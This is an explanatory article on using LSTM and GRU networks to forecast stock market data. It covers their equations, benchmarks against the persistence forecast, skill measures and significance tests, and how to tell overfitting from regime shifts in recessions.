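# Recurrent Neural Networks on Market Data: Generalisation Across Recessions and Tests for Overfitting

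## How recurrent networks are trained to forecast markets

A recurrent neural network is a statistical model for sequences. It processes its input one step at a time and carries forward a set of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the earlier steps. Engineers developed such networks for tasks like speech recognition and translation. Daily share prices also form a sequence, so researchers in finance train the same networks on past market data to forecast the next day. Most use one of two designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, or the gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014.

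Recurrent networks are trained on past data, but market behaviour changes over time. A network trained on the calm years before 2020, for example, then had to make forecasts during the pandemic crash. Researchers disagree about how well these networks perform through such a change and whether including an earlier recession in the training data helps. It is also hard to tell, before trading with a network, whether it has learned a lasting pattern or only chance features of its training years.

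### What the network forecasts

The simplest target is the price level. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. Other researchers forecast the return, which is the percentage change from the previous day's price, so a move from 4,000 to 4,040 is a return of 1%. Because today's price is known, a forecast of tomorrow's price is also a forecast of tomorrow's return, but the errors look very different. Any forecast close to today's price looks excellent on a chart of price levels, even if it gets the direction of the next move wrong half the time.

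A network can also forecast direction alone. Fischer and Krauss (2017), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, labelled each S&P 500 stock 1 if its next-day return matched or beat the median stock's that day, and 0 otherwise. Half the stocks are labelled 1 even in a crash, so the target doesn't reflect the movement of the market as a whole. They then ranked the stocks by the network's estimated probability of a 1 and simulated buying those at the top of the list and short selling those at the bottom, which means selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price.

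Daily returns are close to unpredictable, whichever target one picks. The standard explanation is the efficient-markets hypothesis. If public information showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today and push the price up immediately, so tomorrow's price change mostly reflects news that has yet to arrive. The average daily return is also tiny compared with the variation around it. Fischer and Krauss report an average of 0.04% for the US market from December 1992 to October 2015, with a standard deviation of 1.17%, nearly thirty times as large.

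Sitaula and Opitz show how little predictive signal there is for a model to find. On their test data, the persistence forecast, which simply repeats today's close, had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 53.16 index points. Five linear regressions, which also used interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and several technical indicators, had errors between 54.63 and 55.19 points. The extra information made the forecasts slightly worse because each coefficient estimated from noisy data adds some error to the forecast.

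When researchers report success, the margin is narrow. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM classified 54.3% of its picks correctly when it chose the ten most promising and ten least promising stocks each day, and 52.7% when it chose fifty of each. The 54.3% is an average over 115,000 picks. Someone who forecasts a single index daily makes only about 250 forecasts a year, and guessing by coin toss would be right at least 54.3% of the time in roughly one year out of eleven.

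### The plain recurrent network

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, define a recurrent network by a single rule: the new hidden state is a function of the old hidden state and the current input. In the plain version that function is

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ holds the inputs for day t (such as a return, or a return and an interest rate), hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the day before, W and U are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants called biases. The function tanh squeezes every result to between −1 and 1. After the last day of the window, one more weighted sum turns the hidden state into a forecast. The network applies the same weights every day, so a network that reads 240 days has no more weights than one that reads five.

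Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on past examples, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. For a price target, the error measure is usually mean squared error. For a yes-or-no target, it is usually cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities most heavily. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training may take hundreds. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data produce different networks, so Sitaula and Opitz trained each of their networks thirty times.

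To adjust the weights, the program traces the error back through the window from the last day to the first, a procedure called backpropagation through time. Each step back multiplies the error signal by another factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain that the signal vanishes if these factors stay below one and blows up if they stay above one. Over the 239 steps of a 240-day window, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the signal to about a hundred-billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it nearly eight billion times. Over the four steps of a five-day window, the same factors multiply the signal by 0.66 and 1.46, which is harmless. The solution that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed therefore matters much more for a network given a year of returns than for one given a week.

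### The LSTM, gate by gate

Their cure was a second channel of memory, the cell state, which the network changes mainly by addition. Gates control the traffic into and out of it. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers, so that 0 blocks and 1 lets everything through. In the form that Fischer and Krauss use, an LSTM has three gates. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives:

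fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A list of candidate values, gₜ, holds what the network might add to memory, and the input gate, iₜ, sets how much of it to admit:

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

The new cell state is what remains of the old one plus what the input gate admits, where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry:

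sₜ = fₜ ∘ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ

The output gate then sets how much of the cell state to expose as the hidden state, which goes on to the next day and, at the end of the window, into the forecast:

oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(sₜ)

Suppose a cell's state is 1.0, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.2, and the candidate value after a bad day is −0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.8. If the output gate is 0.5, the cell outputs 0.5 × tanh(0.8), or about 0.33.

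The additive step keeps the error signal from vanishing. As the signal travels back along the cell state, each day multiplies it only by the value of the forget gate, which training can push close to one. At a value of 0.99, about 9% of the signal remains after 239 steps. The original 1997 cell had no forget gate and kept its whole content at every step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used it to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps in tests on artificial data. Later researchers added the forget gate so that a cell could clear its content.

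Some market studies also use a bidirectional LSTM, in which one layer processes the window forwards and another processes it backwards. The backward layer does not leak future data into the forecast, because every day in the window comes before the day to be forecast.

### The GRU

Cho and colleagues wanted something simpler to compute. Their unit has no separate cell state, and it has two gates instead of three. A reset gate, rₜ, controls how much of the old hidden state enters the candidate, and an update gate, zₜ, blends the old state with that candidate:

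gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = zₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ∘ gₜ

Both GRU gates have the same sigmoid form as the gates of an LSTM, but in practice the two networks differ in how they combine old and new state. If the GRU's update gate keeps 90% of the old state, it admits exactly 10% of the new, whereas an LSTM can keep nearly all of the old and admit nearly all of the new on the same day. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the GRU as a compromise between the plain network's simplicity and the LSTM's long memory, and as the easier of the two gated designs to train.

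### Cutting a price series into examples

Researchers usually get the many examples needed to train a network by sliding a window along a market's single long history. For example, a five-day window over eight invented closing prices (100, 101, 100, 102, 103, 101, 104 and 105) gives three examples, each of which can have the next day's price, return or direction as its target.

| Five closes (input) | Next close | Next return | Direction |
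|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 100, 102, 103 | 101 | −1.9% | down |
| 101, 100, 102, 103, 101 | 104 | +3.0% | up |
| 100, 102, 103, 101, 104 | 105 | +1.0% | up |

A series of n prices gives n − L examples when each window is L days long. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their days, so the examples are far from independent. Sitaula and Opitz use five-day windows, while Fischer and Krauss use 240-day windows, about a trading year. Fischer and Krauss train on 750 days of history for each stock, which gives 510 windows with a known next day, but only three windows fit in that history without overlapping.

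Before training, researchers usually standardise the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both measured on the training data. With the market figures above, a 3% fall becomes −2.6. In a crisis the inputs reach −6 or −8, values that may never have appeared in the training data.

### Three parts of the data

Researchers fit the weights on in-sample data. They hold back validation data to choose settings, such as the number of hidden units, or to decide when to stop training. They measure accuracy on out-of-sample data, which should not have been used for training or validation. Papers also call this data the test set, the hold-out set or the trading period.

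Sitaula and Opitz used the first 80% of their series for training, about 3,840 trading days from January 2006 to September 2021, with the last tenth of that period held out for validation. They kept the remaining 966 days, up to July 2025, for out-of-sample testing. Fischer and Krauss divided 1990 to 2015 into 23 overlapping blocks and trained afresh for each one, using 750 days for training and the next 250 for simulated trading. Some other ways of dividing the timeline let information from the test period leak into training.

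### More weights than days

An LSTM layer with i inputs and h hidden units has 4(h(i + 1) + h²) parameters. (Here i and h are counts, not the gate iₜ and the state hₜ.) The factor of four comes from the three gates and the candidate, which each need h × i weights for the inputs, h × h weights for the previous hidden state and h biases. A GRU has three such sets, so it has 3(h(i + 1) + h²) parameters.

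Fischer and Krauss used a network with one input and 25 hidden units. Its hidden layer has 4(25 × 2 + 625) = 2,700 adjustable parameters, and its output layer has 52 more. Ten years of a single index contain about 2,500 trading days, so even this small network would have more parameters than days to learn from.

They avoided the problem by pooling about 500 stocks, which gave about 255,000 training windows per block, or roughly 93 for every weight. (The paper reverses the ratio, giving 93 parameters per observation.) The effective ratio is lower because the windows overlap and stocks tend to rise and fall together on the same day.

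Studies of a single index have less data relative to the number of weights. Wang, Fu and Fan (2023), in *Stock Price Predictability and the Business Cycle via Machine Learning*, forecast the S&P 500 from the index itself and four standard market factors, using two stacked recurrent layers of 32, 64 or 128 units. By the same formula, their LSTM has about 13,200 weights at the smallest width and 200,300 at the largest. Their data set, from 1969 to 2020, covers fewer than 13,000 trading days, and each network was trained on only part of it.

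A model with so much freedom could memorise its examples, so researchers constrain it using methods called regularisation. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. Fischer and Krauss drop a tenth of the units, and Wang and colleagues drop a fifth. A weight penalty adds the size of the weights to the error being minimised, so a large weight is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The L2 penalty uses squared weights and shrinks them all, while the L1 penalty uses absolute values and can push some to exactly zero. Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation data has not improved for a set number of epochs, which is ten in both studies.

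Regularisation methods such as early stopping discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in the training years, but they add no information about conditions that those years did not contain. Early stopping can even select weights less suited to a recession, because a calm validation period favours the weights that did best in calm conditions.

### Recessions, bear markets and regimes

A regime is a period when the market's statistical behaviour is roughly stable, such as a calm expansion or a crisis, and a regime shift is a change from one regime to another. Nobody publishes an official list of regimes, so researchers use recessions, bear markets or periods of high volatility as proxies. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually expressed as an annual figure. The daily 1.17% above corresponds to about 18.5% a year. Volatility tends to cluster, with turbulent days following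 turbulent days, so the size of tomorrow's move is easier to forecast than its direction.

The usual authority on US recessions is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A committee weighs the depth, spread and length of the decline, using measures such as employment and real income. An extreme result on one of these three criteria can make up for a weak result on another, so the collapse of early 2020 counted as a recession although it lasted two months. The committee does not use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output, which the 2001 recession would not have met. It also does not list share prices among its measures.

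A bear market, by contrast, is defined only by share prices. The usual convention is a sustained fall of 20% or more from a recent high (Fortune, 2022). Some definitions also require the fall to last two months, but The Conversation notes that many analysts used the term for the 34% fall of March 2020, which took only weeks.

The test period that Sitaula and Opitz chose, September 2021 to July 2025, contains a bear market but no recession. A Wealth of Common Sense's *A Textbook Non-Recessionary Bear Market* (2023) puts the S&P 500's fall at 25.4% over 282 days, and MarketWatch's *The bull market is turning 4 years old* (2026) dates the closing low, 3,577 points, to 12 October 2022. The NBER has dated no recession since the one that ended in April 2020. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows output still growing at an annualised 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026.

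Chief Investment Officer's *Bear Markets and Recessions Don’t Always Go Together, Says Stovall* reports three earlier bear markets that did not lead to a recession (1961, 1966 and 1987) and three recessions without a preceding bear market (1953, 1960 and 1980). Morningstar's *Do bear markets lead to recessions?* reports that stocks lost between 18% and 20% around a mild recession in 1990, which leaves that episode just outside the official count of bear markets.

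Volatility is not always higher in recessions either. Wang and colleagues found that most recessions were more volatile than the expansions they compared them with, but the 1980 recession and the one that began in 1981 were only about as volatile as the expansions. A network that forecasts well in those two recessions may therefore not have been tested on unusual market conditions.

Recession labels also arrive late. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists delays of four to 21 months between turning points since 1980 and their announcement. NBER announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, a year into the recession. Researchers can sort past data by the turning-point dates, but a forecaster in the autumn of 2008 could not have used them to switch to a model trained for recessions.

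## What counts as forecasting skill

A forecast has skill if it is more accurate than a simple forecast that needs no model. Forecasters call the simple forecast a benchmark. Market forecasts can look very accurate, or very inaccurate, for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, so an error figure means little until there is a benchmark beside it. A common way to put a number on skill is

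skill = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of the benchmark)

A skill of 0.01 means that the model's squared error was 1% lower than the benchmark's. Zero means that the two errors were equal, and a negative number means that the model's error was larger.

### Choosing a benchmark

The usual benchmark for a price is the persistence forecast, which uses today's price as the forecast of tomorrow's. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, explain that this is the best possible forecast if the price follows a random walk, meaning that each day's change is pure noise with an average of zero. A more complex model may then score better on a particular test, but only by luck. They count stock prices among the series that come close to a random walk, which is why the benchmark is so hard to beat.

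For a return, the matching benchmark is zero, since a forecast of no change in price is a forecast of no return. Many researchers use the historical average return instead, because shares have risen over the long run. The choice hardly matters for daily forecasts, because the average daily return is close to zero, but for monthly or yearly forecasts the average is hard to beat. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested variables that earlier papers had used to predict the equity premium, the return on shares above that on a safe asset. None would have helped a real investor beat the historical average, and most would have done harm. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 newer variables on data through 2021. More than a third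 were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample.

Some studies compare neural networks only with each other. *StockBot 2.0* (Mohanty, 2026) ranks seven networks by their errors on Apple and Microsoft shares and concludes that a standard LSTM is the most accurate, but its error tables include no persistence forecast. On Apple, the LSTM's one-day error was 0.31 when it received the true price each day and 0.26 when it ran on its own earlier forecasts, although true prices ought to make it more accurate. A persistence forecast's error on the same scale would have shown whether either figure was good.

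### Squared error rises with volatility

For n outcomes yₜ and their forecasts ŷₜ, mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)²

Suppose daily volatility is 0.8% in a calm year and 2% in a crisis, and the average return is close to zero in both. A forecast of zero every day has a mean squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 in the calm year and 2² = 4.00 in the crisis, which is 6.25 times as much, even though its skill is zero in both periods.

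Suppose a network has no skill in the calm year but removes 2% of the squared error in the crisis. Its error still rises from 0.64 to 3.92. Anyone who looked only at the error would conclude that the network had failed in the crisis, even though that was the only time it was useful. A comparison of errors in recessions and expansions, such as Wang and colleagues' experiment on seven recessions, has to allow for this effect.

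Errors measured in index points also grow with the level of the index, because a 1% move is 10 points when the index is at 1,000 and 60 points when it is at 6,000. Mean absolute percentage error corrects for the price level but still grows with volatility.

Pooling all the days of a long test doesn't solve the problem either. If one day in ten belongs to the crisis, those days produce about 41% of the zero forecast's squared error and so strongly influence the overall score. It is safer to calculate skill separately for each regime, using the benchmark's error on the same days.

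### Correlation with the price level

Many papers report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. With ȳ as the average outcome and m as the average forecast, it is

R = Σ(yₜ − ȳ)(ŷₜ − m) ÷ √(Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷₜ − m)²)

For price levels this number is almost always close to 1. On the test data that Sitaula and Opitz used, the persistence forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the next day's close. A short calculation shows where the figure comes from. If D is the typical daily change and S is the standard deviation of the index level over the whole test, the correlation of a persistence forecast is approximately

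R ≈ 1 − D² ÷ (2S²)

With D at 53 points, a correlation of 0.9973 implies that S was about 720 points. The index moved hundreds of points away from its average over nearly four years but usually moved much less in a day, so each day's level tended to be close to the next day's. A persistence forecast predicts a return of zero every day, so it gives no information about which way the index will move.

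A forecast can even get the direction of the move wrong every day and still have a correlation above 0.99. If a forecaster always predicted a move half the size of the true one and in the opposite direction, the correlation would be about 0.994 with the same values of D and S.

Charts mislead in a similar way because a persistence forecast is the true price line shifted one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap, which can be large on a day when the price jumps.

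### Out-of-sample R²

Out-of-sample R² applies the skill formula to returns, usually with the historical average as the benchmark. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² ÷ Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the return, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast, and r̄ₜ is the benchmark forecast, the average of all returns up to the previous period. Both forecasts use only data that were available at the time. In the volatility example above, with zero as the benchmark, this measure is correctly zero in both periods.

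Even good forecasts of share returns have a very small out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson forecast monthly US share returns from 1927 to 2005 and replied to Goyal and Welch's sceptical results by adding common-sense restrictions to the regressions, such as replacing a negative forecast of the equity premium with zero. With these restrictions, one of their better predictors, a ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%.

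They also worked out what such a number is worth. Consider an investor who dislikes variance and divides money between shares and a safe asset. Without a forecast, the investor's average return above the safe rate is S²/A, where A measures aversion to risk and S is now the Sharpe ratio of shares. With a forecast, it is

(S² + R²) ÷ (A(1 − R²))

The forecast therefore raises the investor's average excess return by a proportion of about R²/S², where S is the Sharpe ratio. Since 1871 the monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares has been 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% then raises the average excess return by about 0.43/1.2, or 36%. Some of this increase is compensation for taking more risk. A monthly R² of 10% would still imply profits that traders would surely have noticed, and Campbell and Thompson advise suspicion of regressions with such high R².

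An R² of zero is also slightly better than it looks. Campbell and Thompson note that when returns are unpredictable, a model that estimates an extra coefficient from noisy data will on average do worse than the benchmark, so its expected R² is below zero. For a network with thousands of weights, it could be much further below zero. A slightly negative R² means that the forecasts were worse than the benchmark, but the network may still have found some signal.

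### Sharpe ratio and certainty-equivalent return

A forecast is useful to an investor if it leads to better trades, so many studies simulate a portfolio and report its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average portfolio return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 gives the annual ratio, so the 0.108 above becomes 0.374. Anyone who just held shares achieved that ratio without forecasting anything. A simulated strategy that mostly holds shares should therefore be compared with buying and holding, and only the difference counts as a sign of skill.

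Certainty-equivalent return subtracts a charge for risk from the average return:

CER = average portfolio return − (A/2) × variance of portfolio returns

A portfolio's certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that would satisfy the investor as much as the risky portfolio does. If the investor's risk-aversion coefficient, A, is 3, a portfolio with an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% has a certainty-equivalent return of 0.08 − 1.5 × 0.0225, or about 4.6%. If the standard deviation doubles to 30%, the certainty-equivalent return falls to −5.5%. The difference in certainty-equivalent return between a portfolio based on a model's forecasts and one based on the benchmark's is the largest annual fee the investor would pay for the model.

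The result depends on the investor's risk aversion. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) reports a test on 355 S&P 500 stocks, each paired with one other asset, from January 2011 to December 2019. The average gain was 5.11% a year for a risk aversion of 2 and 2.2% for a risk aversion of 6. The whole test period falls within one economic expansion, according to NBER's chronology.

Aarab (2020), in *Switching between states and the COVID-19 turbulence*, shows how much absolute results and skill can differ in a recession. Aarab simulated monthly investment in the S&P 500 from January 1980 to September 2020, using linear regressions rather than neural networks. A portfolio based on the historical average had a certainty-equivalent return of 13.00% a year in expansions and −17.46% in recessions. The table shows how much three ways of combining economic predictors gained over that portfolio, after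 trading costs of 0.5% per transaction.

| Forecast | Gain in expansions | Gain in recessions | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | +0.30 | +5.58 | +0.52 |
| Principal components | −1.17 | +5.82 | −0.59 |
| Average of single forecasts | −0.89 | +2.44 | −0.03 |

(All figures are percentage points a year.)

The best of the three in recessions still left its investor with a certainty-equivalent return of about −11.6% in those periods. Judged by results alone, it failed in recessions, although its skill was greatest then. None of the overall gains differed significantly from zero, and an investor who bought the index in 1980 and held it gained 1.51 points over the same benchmark.

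A strategy that sells shares when volatility is high can improve its Sharpe ratio and certainty-equivalent return without predicting the direction of prices, so neither measure isolates skill at forecasting returns. Volatility is also much easier to forecast than direction. Campbell and Thompson controlled for this by estimating variance from the previous five years of returns in every portfolio they compared, so only the return forecasts differed.

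### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a worthless model will beat its benchmark in some test periods. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard check for this in 1995. It starts with the difference between two forecasts' squared errors on each day:

dₜ = (yₜ − ŷ₁ₜ)² − (yₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²

The test asks whether the average difference, d̄, is too far from zero to be luck. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, writes the statistic as

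DM = d̄ ÷ √((c₀ + 2Σcₖ)/n)

Here c₀ is the variance of dₜ, and cₖ is its covariance with its value k periods earlier. The sum runs from 1 to h − 1, where h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. For one-day forecasts the sum is empty, and the statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. A value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Researchers usually add a small-sample correction, which for one-day forecasts multiplies the statistic by √((n − 1)/n) and has almost no effect with hundreds of days of data.

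The test needs a lot of data to detect a realistic amount of skill. Suppose a model makes the best possible use of a weak signal, days are independent, and volatility is constant. The statistic for its advantage over a zero forecast will be about ½√(n × R²) on average. For this average to reach 1.96 in a test of 966 days, about the length that Sitaula and Opitz used, the true R² has to be 1.6%, and even then the model would pass only about half the time. According to NBER's chronology, US recessions between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months on average, or about 216 trading days. The required R² over that length is about 7%, so a single recession is far too short to confirm a plausible amount of skill in daily forecasts.

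The assumption of independence is also less plausible in crises, because large errors cluster in time. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) examines the test when neighbouring values of dₜ are strongly related. As the dependence grows, the test becomes less able to detect a real advantage, and beyond a certain point it indicates differences between equally accurate forecasts.

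*Forecasting* (2020) notes that Diebold and Mariano did not originally intend their test for comparing models, although researchers widely use it that way. This matters for neural networks because two trained networks of the same design can produce different forecasts, and the test compares only those forecasts.

### A benchmark of recurrent networks on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz applied most of these ideas. Their S&P 500 networks had nine inputs: the latest close, five economic and market series such as the VIX (a measure of expected volatility), and three technical indicators. They tried 24 network designs, half LSTMs and half plain recurrent networks, with one to three layers. They used validation data to choose the training settings for each design, then trained each design 30 times, for a total of 720 networks.

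No design beat persistence on average. The table shows the best design of each type and its out-of-sample R², calculated from the errors with persistence as the benchmark.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error (points) | Standard deviation across runs | R² against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | 0 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | – | −5.6% |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 | −3.4% |
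| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 | −4.8% |
| Plain network, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 | −12.0% |
| Plain network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 | −3.1% |

For one-layer plain networks, the table gives the design that Sitaula and Opitz preferred for its stability. Another design had a slightly lower average error but varied much more between runs. Their text gives the three-layer network's error as 54.62, but their results table gives 53.97, which agrees with their later comparisons.

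They then built two ensembles, one from ten of the best LSTMs and one from ten three-layer plain networks, and averaged the forecasts within each. Averaging cancels some of the noise from random starting weights. The errors fell to 53.90 points for the LSTMs and 53.71 for the plain networks, both still higher than persistence's. The Diebold–Mariano statistics were 1.35 and 1.15, with p-values of 0.178 and 0.250, so neither ensemble differed significantly from persistence over the 966 test days. If the LSTM ensemble's average shortfall stayed the same, it would take about 2,000 trading days, or eight years, of test data for the difference to become significant.

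Sitaula and Opitz picked the designs for the ensembles by their average error on the test data, which gave the networks a slight advantage in the comparison. The networks' failure to beat persistence is therefore more convincing.

### Three ways to inflate a result

Earlier papers report much better figures on the same task. Sitaula and Opitz blame three practices: scoring forecasts against smoothed prices, leaving out the persistence benchmark, and reporting only the best of many training runs.

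Smoothing usually means wavelet denoising, which separates a series into slow movements and rapid fluctuations and removes much of the rapid part. Bao, Yue and Rao (2017), in *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders*, made it the first stage of an LSTM system, and *Enhancing stock index prediction* (2025) calls denoising "a necessary means" of improving LSTMs. Sitaula and Opitz accept smoothing the prices that a network learns to predict, but not the prices used to test it, because nobody can trade at a smoothed price.

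A simpler kind of smoothing shows how much this can matter. In this example, prices follow a random walk with typical daily moves of 53.16 points, and the average of the previous, current and next day's closes replaces each close. Today's real close then forecasts tomorrow's smoothed price with an error of about 40 points, because the smoothed price includes today's close. Today's smoothed price has an error of only about 31 points, because it already includes tomorrow's close. Both forecasts have lower errors than persistence had on real prices, although neither has any skill.

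If a paper leaves out persistence, the forecast that repeats the last value, readers can't see that it does as well as the model. Reporting only the best run lowers the reported error by selecting a lucky result. Of the 180 one-layer plain networks, the best had an error of 52.99 points, just below that of persistence, but every design in that group had an average error above 56.

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that the three practices together can turn an honestly measured error of about 55 points into a reported one of about 34. They describe no experiment in which they smoothed the test prices and scored their own networks against them. They estimate that smoothing lowers the error by 10 to 20 points and picking the best run lowers it by 1 to 3, and a fall of 21 points fits within the sum of those ranges. The three-day average above suggests that a drop of this size is possible, but it is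 still unknown how much of the improvement in any particular earlier paper came from smoothing.

### Limits of the benchmark

The result comes from one index, one five-day input window and one split of the data. Sitaula and Opitz recommend repeating the experiment with a walk-forward test and with returns or volatility as the target.

Training on price levels may explain some of the networks' shortfall. The index stood at about 4,500 points when the test began and rose above 6,000, so many of the test prices were higher than any in the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show that machine-learning models trained on raw price levels forecast poorly beyond the range of their training data, and they recommend training on changes instead. A network trained on returns might have come closer to persistence or beaten it.

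The data also include two recessions, but both fall before the test period, so the test doesn't measure how well the networks forecast during a recession. The recession from December 2007 to June 2009 is in the training data. The validation data begin in roughly March 2020, so Sitaula and Opitz chose their settings partly using data from the pandemic crash and recovery.

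## Overfitting, regime shift and noisier markets: three reasons a forecast fails

A network's error can rise on new data for three reasons. The network may have overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in its training data that do not recur. The market may have moved into a different regime. Or returns may have become noisier, so that every forecast has larger errors. An overfitted network needs more data or stronger regularisation, a network facing a regime shift needs examples of the new regime, and a network in a noisier market may need no change.

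### What each cause does to the error

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as an out-of-sample error significantly larger than the in-sample error. They then split the difference into parts that match the three causes. For a linear regression with one input, the split is approximately

out-of-sample MSE − in-sample MSE = (rise in noise variance) + (change in coefficient)² × (variance of input) + 2σ²k/m

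Here σ² is the noise variance in the training period, k is the number of coefficients and m is the number of training days. With several uncorrelated inputs, the middle term is a sum over the inputs. (The 2005 draft halves that term, but direct algebra gives it in full.)

The last term measures overfitting. A regression with k coefficients can fit a fraction k/m of the noise in its training data, which makes the in-sample error too low by σ²k/m. The resulting errors in the coefficients add about σ²k/m to the error on new data.

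Suppose a regression has five standardised inputs and 1,000 training days. Only one input carries signal, with a coefficient of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1%. The table compares the regression with a forecast of zero in five situations.

| Situation | Regression's squared error | Zero forecast's squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.995 | 1.010 | +1.5% |
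| New data, same regime | 1.005 | 1.010 | +0.5% |
| New data, noise doubles | 4.005 | 4.010 | +0.1% |
| New data, noise and inputs double | 4.020 | 4.040 | +0.5% |
| New data, coefficient reverses to −0.1 | 1.045 | 1.010 | −3.5% |

Overfitting is already visible when the regression is tested on new data from the same regime. Its apparent skill falls by two-thirds, although its raw error rises only slightly, from 0.995 to 1.005.

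Noisier outcomes, by contrast, quadruple both errors. If the inputs also vary more, as past returns do in a crisis, skill stays at 0.5%. If only the noise grows, the same small signal explains less of the variation, so skill shrinks towards zero but doesn't turn negative.

When the relation reverses, the regression does much worse than the zero forecast even though volatility has hardly changed. A badly overfitted model also has negative skill on new data, so negative skill alone does not prove that the relation changed. The evidence for a changed relation is that a model had skill on unseen data from the old regime and lost it in the new one.

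Giacomini and Rossi built a statistical test for forecast breakdowns from the average difference between out-of-sample and in-sample errors, corrected to remove the overfitting term. They point out that the test cannot distinguish between types of instability. A rise in noise can trigger it even though the best forecast under squared error is unchanged, so a breakdown alone is not a reason to change the model. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2011), in *Understanding models' forecasting performance*, introduced a method that divides performance into instability, predictive content and overfitting, and used it to study why economic models forecast exchange rates so poorly.

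The formula for overfitting does not apply directly to recurrent networks. Regularisation constrains a network's weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to k. The comparison with unseen data from the same regime works for any model.

### A change in the inputs and a change in the relation

A regime shift can change the distribution of a network's inputs or the relation between those inputs and the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's return from today's. In a crisis, falls of 5% may be much more common than they were in the training data, while the typical move after such a fall stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Alternatively, large falls that used to precede a rebound may now precede further falls, which is called concept drift or outcome shift.

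*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard way to divide a change in average loss between them:

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ is the expected loss for given inputs under the old relation, and Z₁ is the expected loss for the same inputs under the new one. E₀ averages over the old inputs and E₁ over the new. The bracket is the loss added by the change in inputs, and the last term is the loss added by the change in the relation.

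Calculating Z₀ for the new inputs requires old data with similar inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the two relations only on inputs common to both periods. It splits the rest of the loss into two terms, one for hard inputs that have become more frequent and one for inputs that were rare or absent in training. Losses in a market crash fall largely into the second term. If no training day had an input eight standard deviations below average, nobody can tell whether a network fails on such a day because the relation changed or because the network never learned what follows such a fall.

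Banks face a similar problem with models that score borrowers. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes testing first for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributing any remaining decline in performance to deterioration of the model itself. In a procedure like this, mistakes in the earlier steps also count towards the model's deterioration. This would be a bigger problem with market data, where the remaining decline would include a good deal of luck.

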